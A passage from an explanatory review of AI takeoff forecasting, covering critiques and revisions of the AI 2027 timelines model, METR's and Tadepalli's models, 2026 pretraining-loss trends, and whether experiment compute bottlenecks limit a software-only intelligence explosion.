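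| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 weeks | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| Infinite | No limit | Never | 45 months |

In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of these models. One objection was that the starting point barely matters on the superexponential curve. The 45 months depend only on the first doubling time and the 10% reduction, so an AI's horizon would reach infinity on the same day whether it started at 15 nanoseconds or 15 minutes. When someone reran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

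The historical data didn't determine which curve to use. METR had 11 data points, and titotal fitted two different faster-than-exponential curves closely to them, each with three adjustable parameters. One curve goes to infinity by 2030, while the other reaches a time horizon of a few months by then.

titotal also ran the model backwards in time. It implied that AI research in 2022 went at about 0.6 times its normal speed, where 1 is the speed with no help from AI at all. Early chatbots may not have helped much, but they surely didn't slow research down by 40%.

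The more complicated model started with RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, and added time for skills the benchmark doesn't test. The write-up showed a curve fitted to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation didn't use it and instead used dates the forecasters had entered themselves.

### What the forecasters conceded and what they defended

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, from December 2025, accepts several of these points. A bug caused the strange result for 2022. The model assumed that AI multiplied research speed by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 once a superhuman coder existed, and it interpolated between these values. At the halfway point, the code gave their geometric mean, 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the *extra* speed, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add 1, which gives 1.87.

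Fixing that one line made the median forecast for a superhuman coder nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median for the simpler model from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

On RE-Bench, the forecasters replied that they had printed their own dates beside the fitted curve and explained why the two differed. They agreed that the write-up could have been clearer. They also conceded that a widely shared graph of their forecast did not come from either model.

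They kept the superexponential curve and now think they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument starts from the definition of the task horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people. An AI that beats people at tasks of every length would therefore have an infinite horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. They add that long tasks rely on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, that carry over between them, so doubling the horizon should become easier as tasks get longer.

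The first argument is strong, but it shows only that the curve eventually bends. A curve that stays exponential until the horizon reaches several years of work would also be consistent with it, and would give a much later date. Lifland's intuitions also don't fit a constant 10% reduction in effort per doubling. When Lifland estimated how much harder some jumps in task length were than others, the jumps from hours to weeks implied that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, and the jumps from weeks to years implied 30%.

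The forecasters reply to the 15-nanosecond objection that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because a less capable AI would be at an earlier, slower part of the curve. That seems right, but it also means the date depends on two numbers nobody can measure well. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, instead of 10% less, the horizon would become infinite after 56 months instead of 45.

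### The replacement model

The AI Futures Project's new model, also from December 2025, has three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste" (skill at choosing experiments and learning from them), and finally improves itself without human researchers. With Lifland's median inputs, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one, with superexponential growth, had put it in January 2027. The five-year difference had several causes:

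| Change | Approximate delay |
| --- | --- |
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all coding, and software improvements get harder to find | 2 years |
| Updated estimates of inputs, mainly for the task horizon | 1 year |
| Slower growth in compute and in the number of researchers | 1 year |
| Progress also depends on compute for experiments | 1 year |

Most of the delay came from rebuilding the model. Only about seven months came from AI systems falling behind the trend the old model predicted.

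The takeoff forecast also changed. In the old model, once AI had taken over AI research, each doubling of its boost to research speed took about 30% less time than the last. In the new model's median case, better research taste alone makes each doubling take 20% longer, so takeoff needs growing compute or better coding to keep accelerating. The doublings still get faster in 38% of simulations. A plausible change in how the model represents research skill therefore made an intelligence explosion a minority result instead of the expected one.

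The new model kept the task horizon and the superexponential curve. METR found that changing only how much easier each doubling gets could move the forecast date of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that, even after the rebuild, Kokotajlo's median forecast for automated coding still moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

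By August 2026 the forecasters themselves described "huge weaknesses" in relying on the task horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* introduces a simpler method that extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that AI makes coding twice as fast today, that the extra speed (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months, and that the speed-up will be twentyfold when AI can do all the coding. The extra speed must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and points to the spring of 2028. This forecast is less sensitive to its assumptions. If today's speed-up were only 1.2 times, the date would move later by about a year rather than two decades.

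The same update also removed the assumption that a better algorithm improves the AI immediately. In practice, a developer has to train a model with it first, and adding that step made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan, one of the forecasters, suspects that there are more such steps nobody has thought of, and allows for them by giving a 25% chance that takeoff has a minimum length of six months.

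### Would a simpler method be safer?

METR's eight-parameter model is a useful test because it drops the most disputed parts of the AI Futures Project's model. It doesn't use the task horizon, and it assumes that AI never automates quite all of AI research and that extra work on automated tasks can't make up for the tasks that remain. It still predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. METR concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. METR's model gives a later date only if both better AI is slow to lead to automation and software improvements become much harder to find.

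That is fairly good evidence that the early-2030s forecast doesn't depend on the superexponential curve. But the inputs are still educated guesses. One input, the growth in effective compute needed for AI to go from automating 50% of AI research to 73%, ranges from about 4.5 times to 67 times. The model also can't be checked against earlier years, because AI did so little AI research before 2025. Much of the disagreement with critics is about whether progress will "hit a wall", a question the conclusion sets aside.

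Extrapolating from past data also depends on assumptions, because someone has to choose the curve and the data. When Kokotajlo replaced the superexponential curve with an exponential one, the date for automated coding moved from 2029 to 2034. Using the faster doubling time of about four months seen since 2024, instead of the long-run average, brought it back to 2030.

titotal's advice is to avoid precise forecasts and make plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project agrees about the plans but replies that people can't avoid forecasting. Someone deciding whether to spend three years at law school has to take some view on whether AI will soon do legal work, and ignoring the question amounts to assuming that it won't. The choice, on this view, is between judgement with a model and judgement without one. *The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal,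 takes a similar position while accepting most of the criticisms. Its author had already set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when experimenting with the code.

The forecasters have the stronger argument here, because expert judgement also rests on assumptions, and nobody can inspect them. titotal could find the faulty line in the *AI 2027 model* because the code was public, and anyone could then work out that the error changed the forecast by nine months. Models can also predict transformative AI too late. The AI Futures Project points out that Davidson's model underestimated some key inputs, and that correcting them moves its median for transformative AI from about 2040 to about 2030.

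None of this makes the dates reliable. A formal model can show what follows from its assumptions and which of them matter most, and a result deserves more confidence if it holds when the equations change. The forecast that most AI research will be automated by the early 2030s has passed a limited version of that test. Estimates of how long takeoff will last have not passed it, since METR's model doesn't forecast takeoff length and the AI Futures Project's median changed substantially when the equations did. Kokotajlo also trusts the project's model less on the speed of takeoff than on when it will begin.

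## Can one number stand for everything that makes AI more capable?

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that effective compute treats every better method, even improved filtering of training data, as a multiplier on training compute. This works well if the multiplier is roughly the same for legal work as for programming, and for small training runs as for huge ones. It also helps if making AI cheaper has much the same effect as making it able to do new things.

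Critics have challenged all of these assumptions, mostly to argue that takeoff will be slower than the models predict. But data from 2026 suggest that a single number can also hide fast progress.

### Data that compute can't buy

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman at everything. AI systems get good at what they can practise, and for most jobs there is nothing to practise on. Programmers have made a vast amount of their actual work public, in the form of code. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the work. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Claude, for example, can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion but isn't very good at playing it.

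A more efficient learning algorithm doesn't help if the relevant data doesn't exist. Reed doubts that simulations can supply it, partly because an AI that doesn't yet understand a task can't tell whether its simulation is any good. This is a problem even in programming, where checking is relatively easy. On SWE-bench, a test that uses real software projects, the projects' maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automated graders accept.

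Some of the information also doesn't exist until someone acts. Customers show whether they want a new product by choosing whether to buy it, and no amount of computation in a data centre can replace that. Reed concludes that companies will have to deploy AI throughout the economy to make it broadly superintelligent. The spread of AI would then contribute to further progress as well as result from it.

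Some evidence suggests that AI improves mainly at the tasks it is trained on. Companies now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks in an artificial environment and gets a reward when it succeeds. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, which describes each one as a week's work for an engineer fixing a single failure seen in a leading model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress on three measures of capability sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, but progress on a fourth did not. The fourth used a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training hasn't focused on.

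Davidson replied, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that AI can probably learn to learn much faster. A teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, many orders of magnitude less than Waymo needed to train its driverless cars. If automated researchers discovered a comparably efficient algorithm, AI could learn a wide range of skills in digital environments, and a small amount of real-world data might be enough to confirm that the algorithm works elsewhere.

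AI can also produce its own training data when answers are easier to check than to find. In mathematics, it can generate many problems, keep the solutions that pass a check, and train the next model on those. Transformer reports that AI companies' spending on outside data has risen to billions of dollars a year, and that some guesses put data generation at around 20% of their compute.

But building good environments still takes scarce experts. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them for several leading developers, told Transformer that the supply of top specialists is limited and that rushing the work produces "slop". Reed argues that even if every employee at the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, collecting the data would take months, the first attempt to use it would fail, and researchers would then need time to work out why. Reed thinks many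 such delays would make takeoff several years longer.

Much of this disagreement is about whether more compute can produce the experience AI needs to learn from. If AI can generate useful practice for itself, a modeller can add the compute this takes to the total requirement. But if AI has to learn from events in the world, it must wait for those events to happen, however many chips it has. A million AIs running a million shops could learn a great deal in parallel, but none of them could see a full year's accounts in less than a year.

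The mathematical results of autumn 2026 show that AI can improve extremely fast in a field where it can check its own answers. Both sides expected this, so the results don't settle the question. AI research is only partly such a field. A program either runs or doesn't, and many experiments produce a score within days, but it can take years to learn whether a research direction was worth pursuing.

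The data objection is therefore stronger against Davidson's full takeoff, which requires AI to do all cognitive tasks, than against rapid automation of AI research. Reed's claim that broad superintelligence *requires* deployment goes beyond the evidence, since nobody knows how efficient learning algorithms can become. But a delay of some years is quite plausible in jobs with slow feedback, and Davidson's adjustment of about 30% for data gathering and other frictions looks small by comparison.

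### Algorithms that work better at scale

Algorithmic progress may also depend on how much hardware a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues argued this in 2025 using ablation experiments, in which researchers remove or replace one component of a model and measure how much performance drops.

Suppose a new method needs half as much compute as an old one to get the same performance in a small training run of 10²⁰ FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. At 10²⁵ FLOP, the new method is then 64 times as efficient. For runs between these two sizes, the efficiency gain can be anywhere from 2 to 64 times, depending on the size of the run.

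This matters most for a software-only intelligence explosion. Over the past decade, algorithms and hardware improved together, so some of the measured progress in algorithms may have come from using them on more hardware. In the example, a laboratory that moved from small runs to large ones would record a 64-fold improvement, but a factor of 32 would come from the larger scale. That part of the gain would stop growing if the laboratory's stock of chips did. Estimates based on past progress would then exaggerate how much AI could achieve by improving algorithms on fixed hardware.

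Reed raises a related doubt, citing the researchers Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute much of the improvement in capability per FLOP to better data rather than better algorithms. If they are right, automated programmers may find it hard to maintain the historical rate of improvement, because someone also has to find or make the data.

*I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, an online comment, points out that Gundlach and colleagues tested only six components in their experiments and left out many techniques used in the most advanced models with published designs, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. One technique divides parts of the model into 256 specialised "experts" and uses only eight of them, plus a shared one, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Others compress the model's working memory or train it to predict several tokens at once.

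This is a good reason not to treat the six components as the total of recent progress. It doesn't show that the omitted techniques work equally well at every scale, and some may depend on scale even more.

In Davidson's main model, hardware keeps growing throughout takeoff, so algorithms that work better at scale would keep getting more valuable. The objection therefore weakens that forecast much less than one in which AI progress accelerates on existing chips.

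### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

Standard growth models measure research effort in interchangeable units, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out the odd implication that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. By the same reasoning, a very large number of cheap AIs could replace one that can do things they can't.

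Tadepalli's model divides AI research into many tasks and tracks two quantities instead of one. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. The model holds the number of human researchers and the stock of chips fixed.

Each quantity has its own elasticity. When the general level of AI technology rises by 1%, the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ%, and efficiency rises by η%. A software-only intelligence explosion happens only if both of these conditions hold:

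efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

Here β is how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. The value of λ is 1 if researchers working in parallel never duplicate each other's work, and lower if they do.

Efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Capability returns are the same measure for the most research output possible with unlimited AI labour, given the tasks that still require humans. A value above 1 means that each doubling of research effort yields more than enough improvement to produce the next, so progress accelerates. When tasks are hard to substitute for one another (low σ), capability has to improve faster to meet its condition for acceleration.

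Fast progress in AI efficiency can't make up for slow progress in capability, or vice versa. If only efficiency improves, AI gets cheaper at tasks it could already do, but the work is still held up by the tasks that people have to do. When capability improves alone, AI can do more tasks, but the same chips have to be spread across them without any increase in the total supply of AI labour.

Tadepalli estimated efficiency returns by combining four measurements of how fast the compute needed for a fixed result has fallen. Based on these, efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the logarithmic growth rates, 0.92 to 0.86, is 1.07, which is only just enough for an explosion.

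Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli inferred capability from METR's task horizon. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon makes AI able to do about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the horizon growth that came from more compute, capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold.

Both estimates are very uncertain, with 95% ranges of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. In 200,000 simulations that varied all the inputs, the results were:

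| Conditions met | Share of simulations |
| --- | --- |
| Both, so there is an explosion | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability, because it depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates. A more robust result is that efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of about ten, and this input matters more than all the others combined. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

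The model has its own simplifications. Within each task, it treats giving a better answer as equivalent to using less compute, so the problem with the first-year students recurs on a smaller scale. It also measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a person, although a short task can be hard for AI if there is no data to train on. Finally, it includes the compute used to run AI researchers but not the compute they need for training and experiments.

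A fast takeoff also doesn't require an explosion in Tadepalli's sense of an acceleration that never ends. Suppose a laboratory's chips can supply 999 times as much research labour as its human staff, but AI can do only some of the tasks. Improving capability alone could then raise research output up to 1,000-fold before the supply of AI labour became the limit. That increase might well be enough to take AI from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them. Separating efficiency from capability is therefore a good reason to doubt runaway growth on fixed hardware, but a weaker reason to doubt a takeoff of a few years.

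### Pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026

Raw training compute can also be a poor guide to how advanced AI is. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on data Anthropic published in December. At the chip prices in *GATE*, a billion dollars' worth of H100s could do about ten times that much computation in a year. Effective compute should account for the better methods that made these models possible, but it is harder to measure than pretraining loss.

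In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly it predicts text it didn't see in training. To calculate it, researchers take the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.99 corresponds to a typical probability of 37%, and a loss of 0.76 to 47%.

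In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from OpenAI's own code.

| Model | Loss | Ability that Pachocki associates with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | About 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |

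METR then analysed the 13 published models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports two straight-line fits to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio depends on how one fits the trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as roughly four to ten times.

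Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. At the 2026 rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months.

Standard scaling laws suggest that the decline in loss will slow down. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and each tenfold increase in effective compute removes about the same fraction of the remaining distance to it. Say a model's loss is 0.40 above the floor, and a year of steady growth in effective compute removes a tenth of that distance. Loss falls by 0.040 in the first year, 0.036 in the second and 0.032 in the third. For loss to start falling seven times as fast under the same scaling law, effective compute must grow more than seven times as fast, measured in orders of magnitude a year.

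That is a remarkable acceleration, but the earlier years were unusually slow. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. *gw's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and benefited from all the accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had similarly described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research.

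OpenAI's account is consistent with this. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a smaller extent to automation. It also says that AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer Jared Kaplan published on 4 December, also suggests that part of the jump was catching up. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, perhaps partly because Anthropic's had kept falling before then. The two companies used different test data, so their losses aren't directly comparable.

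There are also some doubts about the measurements. They used little test text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which affects the scores. But that change came too early to easily explain a bend in February 2026.

The most likely explanation is that OpenAI was catching up and pretraining still had a lot of room for improvement. This is evidence against the view that the easy gains in pretraining were nearly exhausted, but only weak evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

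### How closely does ability follow loss?

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss measures only pretraining and is unaffected by reinforcement learning. The effect of reinforcement learning can be very large. IT之家 reports these figures from Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, where the score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of benchmark results:

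| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 is far more capable than GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than any of them but scores well below o3. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, with scores rising from 130 to 140 while loss stayed nearly the same. A forecaster who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025.

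In 2026, by contrast, loss started falling much faster, but Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index showed a matching change. On 5 December, METR researchers tentatively suggested that the mismatch arises because models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons well at length can do better on benchmarks even if its pretraining has barely improved, so better reasoning could have raised scores in the years when loss was flat.

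The indices may also be missing something. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that equal steps on any of these scales needn't be equal steps in ability. It compares loss to reaction time in people, which is related to intelligence but not proportional to it. OpenAI similarly argues that as loss approaches its floor, it will fall more slowly, even though each small drop may bring a larger gain in intelligence.

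Pachocki also writes that it wasn't clear beforehand that groundbreaking mathematics would appear at about 0.76. He thinks a similar avalanche of discoveries in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, though he acknowledges that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does.

The choice of measure can therefore bias a takeoff model's forecast in either direction. Fitting effective compute to OpenAI's loss before 2026 would have made progress look almost stalled during years when reasoning models improved enormously. Fitting it to benchmark scores would have hidden the later acceleration in pretraining. A model with separate terms for pretraining, reinforcement learning and the cost of running AI would avoid some of these errors, but it would need more inputs that nobody has measured well.

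## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments stop AI from speeding up AI research?

AI researchers find better algorithms largely by training a model with a new method, comparing it with one trained the old way, and keeping the new method if it does better. Experiment compute is the computing power used for these trials, as distinct from training or running a finished model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

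Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 100,000 chips for experiments, so each researcher gets 100. It then builds an AI that can do the researchers' jobs and runs a million copies of it on other machines. There is now one experiment chip for every ten copies, so most of them have to wait to run experiments, however good their ideas are.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calls a shortage of computing power for experiments the best objection to a software-only intelligence explosion. Ideas get harder to find, so an AI company might not keep up a very fast pace even after its AIs have got as much as they can out of each chip. If each improvement takes more experiments than the last and the number of chips stays the same, progress slows down again.

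### How far can researchers stretch a fixed stock of chips?

Economists usually state the objection with the same kind of formula that applies to a bakery's ovens and bakers. Research output, *F*, depends on experiment compute, *K*, and research labour, *L*:

*F* = [γ*K*^ρ + (1 − γ)*L*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, and γ is the weight on compute. Let *K* and *L* both equal 1 today, so that *F* is also 1.

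When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so *L*^ρ gets closer and closer to zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term is left:

maximum *F* = γ^(1/ρ) × *K*

If compute and labour have equal weights and compute stays at today's level, the maximum is 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). An elasticity of 0.5 gives 2¹ = 2, an elasticity of 0.8 gives 2⁴ = 16, and an elasticity of 0.9 gives 2⁹ = 512. This is how many times research output rises for different increases in labour:

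| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | A million times | Unlimited |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

Epoch AI argued that a software-only intelligence explosion would fizzle out before AI had become ten times as efficient, using an elasticity of about 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson isn't sure how Epoch AI got the tenfold figure, but agrees that the formula with this elasticity would cap research at about six times today's speed. Estimates from the rest of the economy imply caps of about 2 to about 100 times today's speed.

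So a small difference in elasticity hardly matters at first, but eventually has an enormous effect. With ten times the labour, every row of the table gives roughly a two- to threefold increase, so it is very hard to estimate the elasticity from AI's early effects on research.

The equal weights are also just a convention. If a company minimises its costs, each input's weight today equals its share of research spending, and compute's share may well be more than half. With a weight of two-thirds on compute, the cap falls from 2 to 1.5 for an elasticity of 0.5, from 16 to 5 for 0.8, and from 512 to 38 for 0.9.

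### An attempt to measure the elasticity

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI companies directly. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to chips, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy a lot more compute per researcher. A company that can't will carry on much as before. In symbols:

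ln(*K*/*H*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + a constant

*H* is the number of human staff, *w* is their wage and *r* is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, and companies respond by using 2% more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Some of the data is good, such as the wages in DeepMind's financial statements, but much of the rest is guesswork from job advertisements and salary websites. Nobody publishes a history of research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

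The elasticity estimated from these data was 2.58. That would make compute and labour good substitutes and mean that research output has no cap.

But this treats a unit of compute as equally useful for research in 2014 and in 2024. If researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones, an experiment takes more and more compute as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

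*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

The factor *x* allows for learning from smaller trials. If researchers can reliably extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the size, *x* is 1,000.

In this version, the estimated elasticity is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers doesn't help unless the number of experiments grows too.

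The estimates differ so much because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. If a unit of compute becomes 25% cheaper in a year but the largest training run uses four times as much of it, an experiment at that scale costs three times as much as before (4 × 0.75). Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If we go by the falling price of compute, it looks like they were substituting compute for researchers. But if the cost of experiments rose faster than researchers' pay, it looks like companies had to keep paying for experiments even as they became relatively more expensive.

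The pattern holds in most of the checks that Whitfill and Wu ran:

| Data or method | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier experiments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the critical value of 1. With equal weights, it implies a cap of a bit over 300. The cap is high, and the estimate isn't clearly different from 1, but it still shows how fragile the optimistic result is.

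The pessimistic result has a bigger problem, which is that research compute is always a third of training compute in the data, so the number of frontier experiments changes only through *x*. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio has changed. The two results show that the answer depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to large models. This kind of data can't settle that, so the answer may not lie between them.

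### Why AI research may be less constrained than a factory

Davidson published a list of replies to the objection in April 2025, before Whitfill and Wu's estimates. Several of these replies are reasons not to apply numbers from the wider economy to AI research. Economists typically estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two. A software-only intelligence explosion would change that ratio by many orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over such a wide range.

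Measurements over longer periods also tend to find weaker bottlenecks. The economist Charles Jones suggests that firms can't do much with extra workers at first, but later invent ways of working that use them better. Davidson thinks very fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. This seems optimistic, since finding the best way to organise research may itself take experiments.

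The economic data also cover only increases in the number of workers, whereas AI would add workers who are smarter and faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but better researchers do need fewer experiments, because more of the experiments they choose are worth running.

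The most direct reply to Whitfill and Wu's pessimistic estimate is that researchers need experiments, not compute as such. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Software progress therefore increases the supply of both experiments and AI labour.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the frontier matter, and these get bigger as AI improves. Davidson replies that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's stock of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over ten years. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it didn't.

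This is strong evidence against an elasticity near zero. But if some algorithms work better at larger scale, as Gundlach and colleagues argued, growing training runs may have produced gains that hid a slowdown elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which AI's capability equals *T* times the smaller of *A* and *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Once *A* is larger than *T*, better algorithms add nothing until training compute grows. They also offer a more hopeful explanation for the same data. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected large runs, and might look for different ones if compute stopped growing.

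Davidson also argues that the caps are too low to believe. If an elasticity of 0.71 were right, trillions of superintelligent researchers could improve algorithms only about six times as fast as people do now. But such researchers could run smaller experiments, stop the unpromising ones early, make every piece of software on the chips run faster and come up with far better ideas to test. Davidson finds a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Davidson acknowledges, though, that someone who thinks experiments are indispensable could accept the low cap.

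The last reply is that AI research can still speed up if just one route to better AI avoids the compute limit. If compute is too scarce for large experiments, researchers might make progress by extrapolating from small ones, by improving the software that lets a finished model use tools, or by having AI generate better training data. The formula treats compute as an input to all research, but a shortage may limit some kinds much more than others.

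The million AIs in the opening example also run on chips, so a company with too many AI researchers and too few experiments can switch off some of the AIs and use their chips for experiments. If half of its chips run AIs and half run experiments, moving nearly all of the AIs' chips to experiments would almost double experiment compute, but the company could only get this gain once.

Davidson's range for ρ corresponds to a cap of 32 or more. He says the exact value within that range makes little difference until AI labour is thousands of times larger than the human contribution, but this slightly understates its effect. With 1,000 times the labour, research output rises 10-fold when ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold when ρ is 0. With 100,000 times the labour, it rises 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. Still, even a tenfold increase in research output would be a very big change.

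Davidson tentatively estimates a 10–40% chance that AI improves effective training compute by at least five orders of magnitude within a year, without more hardware. That is much higher than a simple application of the economic estimates would suggest. Even so, Davidson, one of the main proponents of the idea, thinks such an explosion will probably not happen.

### How strong does the feedback have to be?

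Whether AI progress would keep accelerating depends on more than the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu derive conditions for a software-only intelligence explosion, assuming that AI can fully replace human researchers and that the stock of chips is fixed. As in Tadepalli's model, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work.

| Elasticity between compute and labour | Condition for an explosion |
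| --- | --- |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve |
| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ/β > 1 |
| Above 1 | λ/β > 1 |

Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible that ideas get easier to find. If they did, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI's help.

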